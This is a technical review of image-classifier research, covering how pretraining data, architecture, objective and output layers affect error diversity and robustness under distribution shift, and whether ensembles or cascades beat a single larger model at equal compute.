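### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues took BiT networks pretrained on JFT, trained them further on ImageNet, and measured their effective robustness after each pass through the training images. On ImageNetV2, it rose to a peak and then disappeared by the end of training, even though accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 kept improving. Networks that started from random weights showed no significant effective robustness at any stage. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, the JFT-pretrained network kept some of its effective robustness to the end.

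To see whether errors changed as well, they compared four models with the standard ImageNet models:

- the largest BiT network at its peak of effective robustness
- the same network at the end of training
- zero-shot CLIP
- CLIP with a classifier fitted to ImageNet's labels

The BiT network at its peak and zero-shot CLIP had higher dominance probabilities than the standard models had with one another. By the end of training, the BiT network's errors resembled those of a standard model. The closeness condition still held for the robust models, so they were off the line because their errors were dissimilar. Fitted CLIP had almost no effective robustness even though its dominance probabilities were still higher than usual, so somewhat unusual errors are evidently not enough to make a model effectively robust.

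The standard models all misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test images. At its peak, the BiT network classified 10% of these correctly, or 237 images, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. The 237 images came from 198 classes, with at most three from any class, and Andreassen and colleagues saw no pattern in them. This spread suggests that BiT's correct answers did not simply come from a few classes that were hard for the standard models. The images make up only 0.5% of the test set, so they could add little to an ensemble's accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues interpret the result as a difference in which images are hard, with the order of difficulty largely the same across standard models but different for the robust ones.

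Andreassen and colleagues tested whether the network loses its robustness because it forgets what it first learned, using a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the later training kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63%, compared with 39% without them, but preserved no additional effective robustness.

### Architecture

The robust models differed from the standard ones in several ways, so these results do not identify the cause. Isolating the effect of architecture would require training different designs on the same data with the same objective. *Unveiling Backbone Effects in CLIP* (Rodriguez-Opazo, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) comes close by comparing five CLIP models that differ in the backbone, the network that turns an image into features. Two of the backbones are ResNets and three are vision transformers.

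The best of the five backbones, ViT-L/14, was right on 37,766 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images, or 75.5%. At least one of the five was right on 42,644, which gives an oracle accuracy of 85.3%. Each of the four weaker backbones was the only correct one on 435 to 605 images. However, the backbones also differ in size, and their accuracies range from 60% to 76%. The five did not include a second copy of any backbone trained with a new seed. Some of the ten-point difference would appear even with five copies of a single design trained with different seeds, since oracle accuracy can only rise as models are added.

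The list published by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues includes a reseeded network, whose independence ratio with the base ResNet-50 was 23%. The ratios for 16 other convolutional networks trained on the same labels ranged from 27% to 33%. Transformers might be expected to differ more, because they relate patches from all over the image to one another, whereas convolutional networks scan it with small filters. ViT-B/16 had the highest ratio of any architecture, at 37%, but two smaller transformers were within the convolutional range, at 30% and 32%. Neither of these two isolates the effect of architecture, because one had learned partly from another network's answers and the other had first been trained on ImageNet-21k. With only one transformer free of these complications, it is too early to say that transformers as a group err differently.

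A recent comparison from another field also found that architecture changed how many errors a model made more than where it made them. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten designs on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each pixel, using test areas separate from the training areas. The best and worst designs differed by 0.173 on a score from 0 to 1, about eleven times the typical variation between seeds. Yet 30% of the pixels that at least one design got wrong were misclassified by seven or more. Errors overlapped even more among the four strongest designs (0.537) than among all ten (0.471), although those four came from four different families. With one of the seeds, all ten failed on the same 1,779 pixels, almost all from two classes. Labelling pixels from a few scenes is very different from classifying photographs, so the exact figures may not carry over.

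### Training objective

*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa et al., 2020) compared 24 networks trained on ImageNet's labels with eight self-supervised networks, which learned their features without labels. The test images were silhouettes, outlines, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of networks with different objectives failed on the same images about as consistently as pairs with the same objective.

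That is evidence against a large effect of the objective, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The supervised group mixed many architectures, from AlexNet to WideResNet, while the self-supervised networks were all ResNet-50s or wider versions. Differences in architecture may therefore have lowered the similarity within the supervised group and hidden an effect of the objective. The self-supervised networks also all needed a final classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. None of the test images were ordinary photographs.

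The measure that Geirhos and colleagues used, error consistency (κ), is also noisy. It is 1 if two classifiers are always right or wrong together and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that for two equally accurate classifiers, κ is the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other to produce their agreement. If the accuracies differ, κ cannot reach 1, even if the classifiers are otherwise as similar as possible. Even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed two popular benchmarks that compare networks with people, many of the reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant. With this much noise, Geirhos and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect of the objective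 in 2020.

The self-supervised SimCLR offers a rough check on ordinary photographs, where 50,000 test images keep sampling noise small. Its independence ratio with ResNet-50 was 34%, just above the range for other convolutional networks, so in this one case changing the objective mattered about as much as changing the architecture. In tests by Geirhos and colleagues, SimCLR also coped much better than the other networks with some kinds of image noise. They could not tell whether this was due to the objective or to the ways SimCLR alters images during training.

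Larger changes to the objective may have larger effects. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) examined Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which generate pictures from text. Such a model can classify an image by testing which class name best helps it reconstruct the image. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, ordinary classifiers made similar errors, while the generative models' errors were more like people's. But the generative models also differ from ordinary classifiers in architecture and training data, and they rely on class names instead of a classifier trained on labels.

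Matching images with text is the objective that matters most for the best ensembles, but it is not necessary for effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues took a BiT network trained on JFT's labels and translated its answers into ImageNet classes using a hand-made table. The network had about as much effective robustness as zero-shot CLIP, although it was about five points less accurate on ImageNet.

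### Training data

That leaves the data as a likely cause, and the BiT experiments are some of the most controlled evidence. Andreassen and colleagues took networks of one design trained on random fractions of JFT and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Peak effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 rose with the amount of JFT data. It levelled off at around 32 million images, possibly because all the networks had trained for the same number of steps. In two of the three network sizes tested, the peak was also higher after training on JFT than on ImageNet alone. But Taori and colleagues found that training on smaller random samples of ImageNet did not change effective robustness. More images seem to help when they come from outside the reference training set.

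These experiments measured robustness, and the networks' errors may not have changed to the same degree. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) allows a more direct comparison by reporting accuracies for ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on different datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| First training set | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
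|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, with labels | 84.5% | 74.0% | 43.2% | 56.8% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI's 400 million images with text | 85.3% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 65.9% | 50.9% | 50.7% |
| LAION-2B, web images with text | 85.5% | 75.6% | 41.5% | 68.8% | 55.4% | 51.1% |

The two image-text networks have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The one trained on OpenAI's data leads by 5.8 percentage points on ImageNet-A, and the one trained on LAION leads by 4.5 on ImageNet-Sketch. Error inconsistency, the share of images that exactly one of the two networks classifies correctly, is always at least as large as the accuracy gap, so it is at least 5.8% on ImageNet-A and 4.5% on ImageNet-Sketch. It is probably much higher, but the accuracies alone are not enough to calculate it.

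The effects of different web data can thus persist after both networks have learned from ImageNet's labels, without showing up on ordinary test images. This fits the finding that effective robustness disappeared on ImageNetV2 but partly remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The main confound is dataset size, because LAION-2B is several times larger than OpenAI's collection. The ImageNet-21k network is even harder to compare because its pretraining also used a different objective.

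A newer study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), controls the factors better but measures how widely the features inside one network recur in others, not how errors differ. It included seven CLIP networks that differed only in their web dataset and 25 ResNet-50s that had learned different visual tasks from the same images. Neither the choice nor the size of the training set made a substantial difference, and no single factor accounted for how common a network's features were. Only an extreme restriction of the data had a clear effect. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for otherwise identical networks trained on varied objects.

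Models trained on different web data may not make the same errors, even if their features are similar. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with six other models and found little correlation between the similarity of their features and the similarity of their errors. Two networks can have much the same features and still weigh them differently when choosing a class.

### The output layer

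A network's output layer turns its features into a choice of class. The next table uses figures from Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues to compare versions of one network with and without ImageNet's labels, keeping the architecture and original training data the same. The independence ratios are calculated, and each is for a pair that includes ResNet-50.

| Network | Accuracy without ImageNet labels | Independence ratio | Accuracy with ImageNet labels | Independence ratio |
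|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 75.5% | 62% | 84.7% | 36% |
| CLIP-L | 76.6% | 59% | 85.0% | 33% |
| BiT, trained on JFT | 65.6% | 54% | 82.9% | 36% |
| CLIP-S | 63.3% | 46% | 75.7% | 45% |

For three of the four networks, training on ImageNet's labels brings the ratio down to about the level of SimCLR or ViT-B/16, which had seen only ImageNet. BiT is a less exact comparison because fine-tuning can also change its features. But in the experiments by Andreassen and colleagues, the BiT networks that started from JFT kept their features fixed and trained only the output layer, so the features were identical at the network's peak and at the end. Training the new output layer was enough to make the network's errors ordinary and remove its effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

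The original training data may still matter. When ALIGN is used zero-shot, only ALIGN is right on 11.1% of the images and only ResNet-50 on 11.8%. When ALIGN has a classifier fitted to ImageNet's labels, these figures become 12.7% and 4.2%. ALIGN still recognises many images that ResNet-50 misses, and it now also recognises most of the images that only ResNet-50 had recognised. Many of ALIGN's zero-shot errors were therefore probably about class boundaries, since a name such as "crane" could mean either a bird or a machine.

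CLIP-S does not fit this explanation. Its independence ratio hardly changes with a fitted classifier, and ResNet-50 is still the only correct model on 8.7% of the images. Much of the difference probably lies in the features themselves. CLIP-S differs from ResNet-50 in both training data and objective, so comparing them cannot show which is responsible.

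## Whether an ensemble beats one larger model at equal cost

The computation needed to run an ensemble of two networks could instead be used to run one larger network. Even if the two networks make different errors, the ensemble is worth using only if it performs better than the larger network. Many studies report that ensembles beat single models, but each study may be making any of four comparisons, and these often give different results.

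An experiment in *Wisdom of Committees* (Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues, 2020) can illustrate all four. It combined two separately trained EfficientNet-B5s. EfficientNets range from B0 to B7, each larger and more accurate than the one before. The ensemble reached 84.1% accuracy on ImageNet and used 20.5 billion FLOPs (arithmetic operations) to classify each image.

| Compared with | Accuracy | FLOPs | Difference in accuracy |
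|---|---|---|---|
| The average member | 83.3% | 10.3 billion | Ensemble ahead by 0.8 points |
| The best member | About 83.3% | 10.3 billion | Ensemble ahead by about 0.8 points |
| A single model of equal accuracy (B7) | 84.1% | 37 billion | None, by design |
| A single model of similar computation (B6) | 83.7% | 19.1 billion | Ensemble ahead by 0.4 points |

An ensemble takes more compute to run than any one of its members, and the first two comparisons don't account for this. Neither does the third, which Abe and colleagues made to isolate robustness. Only the fourth helps someone with a fixed budget decide what to build.

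Whether an ensemble beats one larger model depends on whether the comparison fixes parameters, computation or running time. Feeding a network larger images adds computation but no parameters, and two networks on two processors may finish sooner than one large network.

### Infinite ensembles of random-feature models

Theory gives a reason to expect an ensemble and a larger model to perform equally well. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied random-feature regression, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. The model uses fixed random functions of the input, called features. For example, a feature might take a randomly weighted sum of the input's numbers and replace a negative total with zero. Training determines only how much each feature counts towards the prediction, as in ordinary linear regression.

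The model is overparameterised if it has more features than training examples. Many different sets of weights can then fit every training label exactly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest weights. In an ensemble, each member draws its own random features but learns from the same examples.

Dern and colleagues compared an ensemble of infinitely many such members with a single model that has infinitely many features. They concluded that the two make the same prediction at every input. The argument runs roughly as follows:

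1. At a new input, split each feature's value into a part that its values at the training inputs predict and a remainder. The coefficients of this prediction depend only on how the features are drawn, so they are the same for every member.
2. Every member fits the training labels exactly. The predictable parts therefore contribute the same weighted sum of training labels to every member's prediction.
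3. That weighted sum is also the prediction of the infinitely wide model.
4. The remainders make the members differ. If their contributions average out to zero, the infinite ensemble is left with the infinitely wide model's prediction.

The fourth step clearly holds when the features are Gaussian, because the remainders are then independent of the values at the training inputs. Dern and colleagues state that it also holds under much weaker conditions, but a small example shows that the equality is not always exact.

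Suppose the models are trained on one example, with label 1. Half of all possible features equal 1 at that example and 0 at a new input, and the other half equal 2 at both. A model with infinitely many features predicts (0 + 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.8 at the new input. A model with two features predicts 0, 0.8 or 1, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so an infinite ensemble of such models predicts 0.65. If each member has twenty features, the ensemble predicts 0.79. An infinite ensemble thus predicts nearly the same as one infinitely wide model when its members have many more features than there are training examples. In a test by Dern and colleagues with six training points, the predictions of an ensemble of 10,000 models were visually indistinguishable from those of the infinitely wide model.

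A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, breaks the exact equality even for Gaussian features. Dern and colleagues prove that the difference grows at most in proportion to the penalty, so it stays small when the penalty is small.

Real ensembles are finite, and then the members' variance matters. For Gaussian features, Dern and colleagues show that the variance of one model's prediction is proportional to

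1 / (number of features − number of training examples − 1)

and averaging divides it by the number of members. With 100 training examples, four members of 201 features each have a combined variance of 1/400 on this scale, while one model with all 804 features has 1/703. The ensemble's variance is 76% higher. With 2,001 features per member, it is only 4% higher. Splitting the features never helps in this calculation, but it costs almost nothing if every member is large.

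Dern and colleagues also compared ensembles of ordinary neural networks with larger single networks on 12,000 records of California house prices. The error fell almost identically for both as the total number of parameters grew. They argue that ensembles should offer no extra robustness either, because the equality holds at each input, wherever the input comes from. They did not test this on shifted images.

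### The "no free lunch" theorem

Whether to split a fixed number of features is also the subject of Ruben, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch from Random Feature Ensembles*. For K members that differ only in their random features,

expected squared error = squared bias + variance / K

where the bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible draws of features. More members reduce the variance term. But if the total number of features is fixed, each member gets fewer of them and is a worse model to begin with. Ruben and colleagues prove that the second effect wins. One model with all the features has the lowest error, and every further split raises it.

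The theorem has several conditions:

- Each arrangement uses the ridge penalty that is best for it.
- The members have equal numbers of features.
- The members learn from the same data, and their features come from the same distribution.
- The errors are the same as they would be with Gaussian features.

The first condition matters in practice because an ensemble can do better than the single model when the penalty is badly chosen. Ruben and colleagues found that ensembles stayed close to the best possible error over a wider range of penalties than the single model did.

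Splitting can also increase the error very little. In tests with 1,024 features in total on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the error rose noticeably only once the number of features per member fell to about the number of training examples. With 64 training examples, that would happen at around 16 members.

The first version of the paper also includes experiments with deep networks, which a later version leaves out of its main text. Ruben and colleagues trained ensembles on CIFAR-10, fixing the total number of parameters in each ensemble at about 350,000 for small convolutional networks and about 30 million for ResNet-18. They scaled the training settings so that thin and wide networks would learn similarly. They also tuned the weight decay, which works like a ridge penalty, and a setting that controls how much the network's features change during training. With both at their best values,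 accuracy fell each time they divided the parameters among more networks.

### Equal numbers of parameters

Earlier experiments had found the opposite. In *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020) divided the roughly 37 million parameters of one WideResNet-28-10 among sixteen networks, each a quarter as wide. On CIFAR-100, the single network reached 80.60% accuracy and the ensemble of sixteen reached 82.52%. They had tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each network size, and the result held when they repeated the search with a different method. Splitting also helped on CIFAR-10 and with VGG networks, at all but the smallest budgets.

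They attribute this to diminishing returns. Widening a small network raises its accuracy quickly, so one network is the better choice when the budget is small. Once the network is wide enough, widening it further helps less than averaging the predictions of several networks.

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, described the returns with a formula. After temperature scaling, the log loss of n networks closely followed

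loss = c + b × nᵃ

where c is the loss of an infinitely large ensemble, b is the most that ensembling can gain, and a is slightly above −1. With a at exactly −1, two networks would achieve half of the possible gain and four would achieve three quarters. From six trained networks of each size, Lobacheva and colleagues could usually predict the best way to divide a budget, or one next to it.

Four networks run one after another took 132 seconds to classify the test images, while one network with the same total number of parameters took 111 seconds. Running the four in parallel could make them faster than the single network.

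Differences in tuning might explain the conflict with Ruben and colleagues' results. Chirkova and colleagues did not control how strongly networks change their features, which can vary with width under ordinary training. Lobacheva and colleagues also suspect that their largest networks needed more regularisation, because ensembles of them gained less than expected. A better-tuned wide network might therefore have matched the sixteen thin ones. Testing this would require applying both tuning procedures to the same architecture and dataset. Until then, splitting is a reasonable option under ordinary tuning, but the evidence does not show that it beats the best possible single network.

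### Equal computation

Ensembles of large networks do well when researchers match computation instead of parameters. Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* that eight narrow networks matched one wide network on CIFAR-10, at about 95% accuracy, with 80 million FLOPs instead of 150 million. On ImageNet, two EfficientNet-B3s beat one B4 and used less computation. But ensembles of the smallest network, B0, offered a much worse trade-off between accuracy and computation than a single B1.

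Wang and colleagues found the same pattern and also measured training time, in days on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | FLOPs per image | Training time (TPU days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B6 | 83.7% | 19.1 billion | 128 |
| B3 + B4 + B4 | 83.6% | 10.6 billion | 88 |
| B7 | 84.1% | 37 billion | 160 |
| B5 + B5 | 84.1% | 20.5 billion | 96 |
| B5 + B5 + B5 | 84.3% | 30.8 billion | 144 |

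Wang and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces the high variance of large networks, which have little bias, but not the high bias of small networks.

These savings also depend on single networks gaining little from additional computation. Moving from B5 to B7 multiplies the computation by 3.6 but raises accuracy by only 0.8 points. An ensemble can more easily beat a larger network when its family has nearly stopped improving with size on the available training data. A different design or more training data could make a larger single network more competitive. The savings do not contradict the theorem of Ruben and colleagues, because the theorem holds the number of features fixed, whereas EfficientNets grow partly by processing larger images.

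### Cascades

Most photographs are easy enough for one network, so running every member on all of them is wasteful. A cascade avoids this by running the members one at a time:

1. Run the first network, usually a cheap one, and take the highest probability it gives to any class.
2. If that probability reaches a chosen threshold, stop and return the answer.
3. Otherwise run the next network, average the logits of all the networks used so far, and check again.
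4. After the last network, return the answer whatever its probability.

Wang and colleagues built a cascade of one B3 followed by three B5s that reached 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet, just above B7. The cascade stopped after the first network for 67.3% of the images and ran all four for only 5.5%. It used an average of 6.9 billion FLOPs per image, less than a fifth of B7's 37 billion. On a TPU, it took an average of 23.2 milliseconds per image, compared with 126.6 for B7.

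A cascade can use far more computation on difficult images than it does on average. One that matched B6 needed 4.1 billion FLOPs on average but up to 25.9 billion, more than B6. When Wang and colleagues limited the worst case, they found another that needed 4.2 billion FLOPs on average and at most 15.0 billion.

Part of the reduction in computation comes from stopping early rather than from combining different networks. Wang and colleagues also made a cascade from a single B6 by running difficult images through it a second time at higher resolution. This cascade matched B7 with 22.8 billion FLOPs. The reduction was much smaller than with the four-network cascade, but it shows that a single model can also use less computation on easy images.

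Cascades may save less computation on shifted photographs. Wang and colleagues set the thresholds with held-out ImageNet images. If unfamiliar images make the first network less confident, more of them will go on to the later networks. If every image needed all four networks, the cascade that matched B7 would use about 33 billion FLOPs, close to what B7 itself uses. If the first network is confident but wrong, the cascade stops before the later networks can correct it.

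### Members with different training

The theorems of Dern and colleagues and of Ruben and colleagues assume that all members are trained on the same data and have the same distribution of features. Such members have the same bias, so averaging can reduce only their variance. Members trained on different data or with different objectives can have different biases, which may partly cancel.

Suppose that on some input one kind of network tends to predict 0.3 too high and another 0.2 too low, whatever their size. Their average is 0.05 too high, so its squared error is 0.0025, compared with 0.09 and 0.04 for the two kinds alone. Enlarging either kind would not achieve this. If both predict too high, by 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.25 too high and the second kind does better alone. Ruben and colleagues say their theory does not cover ensembles of specialised members, trained on different data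 for different parts of a task.

The theorems therefore do not rule out the gains that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found with image-text models, but they do not show that such an ensemble is the best use of the same resources. A fair comparison would be with one larger network trained on all the members' data, perhaps with both objectives.

Kondratyuk and colleagues ran one direct test of varying the architecture alone and found no advantage. They used an automated search to find two or three different architectures that would work well together. When the slowest member took as long to run as a single network, the ensemble did no better than that network, even though it used more computation in total. Combining copies of the best single architecture worked better. The search judged candidates after only ten passes through the training data, so it may have missed good combinations. All the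 networks also learned from the same images.

Kondratyuk, Wang, Chirkova, Lobacheva, Ruben and their colleagues all used ordinary test images in their cost-matched image experiments. For homogeneous ensembles, the accuracy line suggests how performance would change under a mild shift. Two B5s and one B7 have the same ImageNet accuracy, so both should reach about 73% on ImageNetV2. The ensemble would still use less computation but would be no more robust.

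Wortsman and colleagues provide a rough comparison for differently trained members on shifted images. On average, their single network WiSE-FT did better than the ensemble of CLIP and EfficientNet-B6, which takes more computation to run. The ensemble of CLIP and the larger EfficientNet-L2 did better than WiSE-FT but needs even more computation. They did not include a single network with the same total computation as either pair, so it remains unclear whether the second network was worth the extra computation.

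## How much of the difference can be used on shifted and naturally hard images

Differently trained models disagree often enough to leave a wide gap between the best member's accuracy and oracle accuracy. The value of an ensemble depends on how much of that gap a real combination rule closes:

recovered share = (ensemble accuracy − best member's accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − best member's accuracy)

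On ordinary ImageNet photographs, averaging ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN recovered roughly 60% of the gap. The share is harder to estimate for unfamiliar photographs because researchers rarely publish oracle accuracies for them, and because one of the most popular test sets makes models look more different than they are.

### How ImageNet-A exaggerates differences

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that defeated a ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues built it in five steps:

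1. Download photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labelled with one of the 200 classes.
2. Classify ten crops of each photograph with two ResNet-50s, and discard it if any crop gets the right answer.
3. Discard it as well if either network gives the true class more than 15% confidence.
4. Keep at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a lynx.
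5. Pick clear photographs by hand that show only one of the classes.

The networks' filter kept 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, from which the researchers picked 80. They estimate that their graduate students would classify about 90% of the finished set correctly.

The two filtering networks score 0% by construction, so any other model that does reasonably well looks very different from them. This would happen even without a distribution shift. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 alone is right on 11.8% and ALIGN alone on 11.1%. The table shows how each model would score if someone kept only the photographs that one of them gets wrong.

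| Photographs kept | ResNet-50's accuracy | ALIGN's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Those ResNet-50 gets wrong | 0% | 47% |
| Those ALIGN gets wrong | 48% | 0% |

The two models are about equally accurate, but each looks far worse than the other on the images it misclassifies itself. Even a second ResNet-50 trained with a new seed would score about 18% on the images the first one misclassifies.

The real filter is stricter, because a single correct crop removes a photograph. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored only 2.2% on ImageNet-A, whereas classifiers usually reach 90% or more on ordinary photographs of the same classes. DenseNet-121 also scored 2.2%, ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored 28.2%. Many networks therefore share the ResNet-50 weaknesses that the filter selects for. The transformer's lead may come partly from training on blended images, which alone raised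 a ResNet-50's score by about 4 percentage points.

A pair that includes ResNet-50 is a poor test of an ensemble on ImageNet-A, because the ResNet-50 used to filter the dataset gets every image wrong. Zero-shot CLIP scores 77.6%, so its error inconsistency with the filtering network is also 77.6%, compared with about 21% on ordinary photographs. The pair's oracle accuracy is 77.6% too, so the ensemble can at best match CLIP unless it correctly classifies images that both members get wrong. Replacing the filtering network with the newly trained ResNet-50 would raise the oracle accuracy by at most 2.2 points.

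Leaving out ResNet-50 only partly solves the problem, because the filter still disadvantages members that resemble it. This may explain part of CLIP's lead over EfficientNet-B6 on this set. Taori and colleagues found that, among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A small general improvement can therefore look like a large gain in robustness. They cite a similar case in language research, where BERT raised the best score on a filtered test from 59% to 86% after two months.

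### Test sets without this filter

Taori and colleagues class only one of their natural test sets, ImageNet-A, as adversarially filtered, meaning that its images were selected because a chosen network misclassified them. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet were not filtered this way, and the accuracies of standard models follow a close trend on both. An ensemble's position relative to that trend is therefore easier to interpret on these two sets.

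Results on ImageNet-R need more care because some single models are already far above its line. Taori and colleagues found effective robustness of up to 29.1 points among models trained on extra data. Among models trained without extra data, one trained against crafted perturbations was 22.7 points above the line, and one trained on artificially distorted images was 11.2 points above. An ensemble that includes such a model could be above the line because of that member, so the fairest comparison on this set is with the ensemble's own best member.

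### Images on which nearly all models agree

An ensemble has little to gain on images that its members all get right or all get wrong. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) measured how common such images are in the ImageNet validation set. They chose 11 models to be as different as possible, including CLIP, the self-supervised SimCLR, a vision transformer, a recurrent network and a network that uses only small patches of the image.

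| Images | Share |
|---|---|
| "Trivial": at most one model wrong | 46.0% |
| In between | 42.5% |
| "Impossible": at most one model right | 11.5% |

A rule that follows its members will be right on nearly all the trivial images and wrong on nearly all the impossible ones, so its accuracy can hardly exceed 88.5%. The rest of its accuracy depends on the middle group, which makes up 42.5% of the images. To reach 80% overall, the ensemble must be right on 80% of the middle group, which is 34.0% of all images.

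The size of the middle group also overstates how much combining the models could help. Some of the 11 models, such as the heavily compressed SqueezeNet, are weak classifiers. An image that only two weak models miss falls in the middle group, even though the best model already classifies it correctly and any sensible rule for combining the models would too.

Meding and colleagues also compared 13 networks, mostly variants of ResNet-18 that differed in one respect, such as the learning rate, the order of the images or the architecture. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images, and all were wrong on 14.3%. Error consistency, where 0 means chance agreement, was around 0.7 whatever the researchers changed.

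After they removed the trivial and impossible images, error consistency fell sharply and often approached zero. They conclude that the mix of easy and hard images hides real differences between models. That is plausible, but the selection itself lowers agreement. With only two models, removing every image that both get right or both get wrong would leave only disagreements. The effect is weaker with 11 or 13 models, but it still lowers the figure. The result means that differences between an ensemble's members matter on less than half of the ordinary test images.

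Meding and colleagues did not sort shifted images in the same way, but they cite earlier measurements of error consistency for convolutional networks on three shifted sets. The values, 0.48 to 0.67, are only slightly below those on ImageNet. In their own experiment, people rated how unusually each photograph presented its objects, and the models' average accuracy was 61% on normal presentations and 34% on very odd ones. Many photographs in a test set full of odd angles, such as ObjectNet, may therefore be difficult for every member at once, which might be one reason errors stay similar.

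### Rules for combining predictions

On the remaining images, the result depends on how the ensemble resolves disagreements. An invented example with two classes and three members shows how the common rules differ. The first column gives the probability each member assigns to the true class.

| Members' probabilities | Majority vote | Average of probabilities | Average of logits | Most confident member |
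|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.01 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

In the first row, the member that is right is confident and the other two are unsure. Voting follows the majority regardless of confidence. In the second row, one member is badly overconfident. Voting limits it to one vote, and averaging probabilities limits its influence almost as well, because no probability can fall below zero. Averaging logits lets the extreme member outweigh the other two, and choosing the most confident member fails for the same reason.

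No rule helps in the last row, where two members make the same confident mistake. Perkins, Squires and colleagues (2026) object to majority voting for this reason in *MLLM-Routed Heterogeneous Ensembles for Robust Cross-Dataset Image Classification*. They trained ResNet, DINO and CLIP networks to specialise in everyday objects, faces, satellite images or medical scans. Outside their own field, such specialists may share biases and agree on a wrong answer.

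Perkins and colleagues instead use a vision-language model to send each image to one specialist according to its kind. They report that this works about as well as a router trained for the purpose. But the specialists' training data included all four kinds of image, so the method depends on recognising familiar kinds.

Another option is stacking, in which a further model learns from labelled images how to combine the members' outputs. The simplest version gives each member one fixed weight, which can correct for a member that is usually overconfident. However, the weights depend on the images used to fit them, and a large weight that suits a member on photographs may not suit it on sketches. Kumar and colleagues found that weights tuned on familiar data did worse under shift than a plain calibrated average.

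### Combining nine CLIP networks

Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues compared these rules on 21 datasets, ranging from ImageNet to satellite images, handwritten digits and tissue slides. They used nine CLIP networks that differ only in their backbone. All nine started as zero-shot classifiers.

The paper's own method, the Neural Logit Controller, adjusts the weights for each image. A small network takes the features from all nine backbones and outputs one weight per backbone. The ensemble then multiplies each backbone's logits by its weight and adds the results. The table compares each rule with the best single backbone for each dataset. On ImageNet, that backbone scored 76.6%.

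| Rule | ImageNet accuracy | Average change over 21 datasets (points) | Worst and best change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident backbone | 65.2% | −8.9 | −21.4 to −1.1 |
| Most confident backbone, calibrated | 75.9% | −3.2 | −21.7 to +5.4 |
| Majority vote | 76.1% | −0.3 | −9.0 to +5.1 |
| Average of logits | 76.6% | +0.5 | −4.1 to +6.7 |
| Average of logits, calibrated | 76.8% | +0.1 | −18.0 to +6.9 |
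| Fixed weights, genetic search | 78.0% | +1.9 | −2.6 to +6.9 |
| Fixed weights, Super Learner | 78.3% | +3.3 | +0.1 to +8.8 |
| Weights adjusted for each image | 78.8% | +9.3 | +0.1 to +39.1 |

Choosing the most confident backbone did worst, and calibration recovered most of the loss on ImageNet. On handwritten digits, however, calibration lowered the score for averaging logits from 74.8% to 60.9%, while the best backbone alone scored 78.9%. Calibration adjusts a model's confidence by a single factor, which doesn't ensure that the model is more confident on the images it gets right.

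The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of the simple rules, because it uses the best backbone for each dataset as the baseline, and someone without labels would not know which one that is. Always using the largest vision transformer would score 0.9 points less on average than this baseline, so averaging logits gains about 1.4 points over that model.

All nine backbones together have an oracle accuracy of 89.0% on ImageNet, 12.4 points above the best single backbone. Adjusting the weights for each image recovers 2.2 points, or 18% of that gap, while averaging logits recovers none of it.

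No rule could use the whole gap, because even a member that guesses raises oracle accuracy. With two classes, nine independent guessers would have an oracle accuracy of 1 − 0.5⁹, or 99.8%. On the two-class tissue slides, the best backbone scored 63.9% and the oracle 99.1%, but much of that difference could be luck. Lucky guesses matter far less on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

### The 39.1-point gain

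The largest gain was on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, where accuracy rose from 48.0% to 87.1% using the full labelled training set. Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues also say their method works with as little as one labelled image per class, but the gain on EuroSAT was then 7.0 points. With 32 labelled images per class, it was 3.6 points.

With one label per class, the average gain across all 21 datasets was 2.2 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 2.0 to a gain of 8.0. Even with full training sets, the median gain was 5.0 points, below the average of 9.3.

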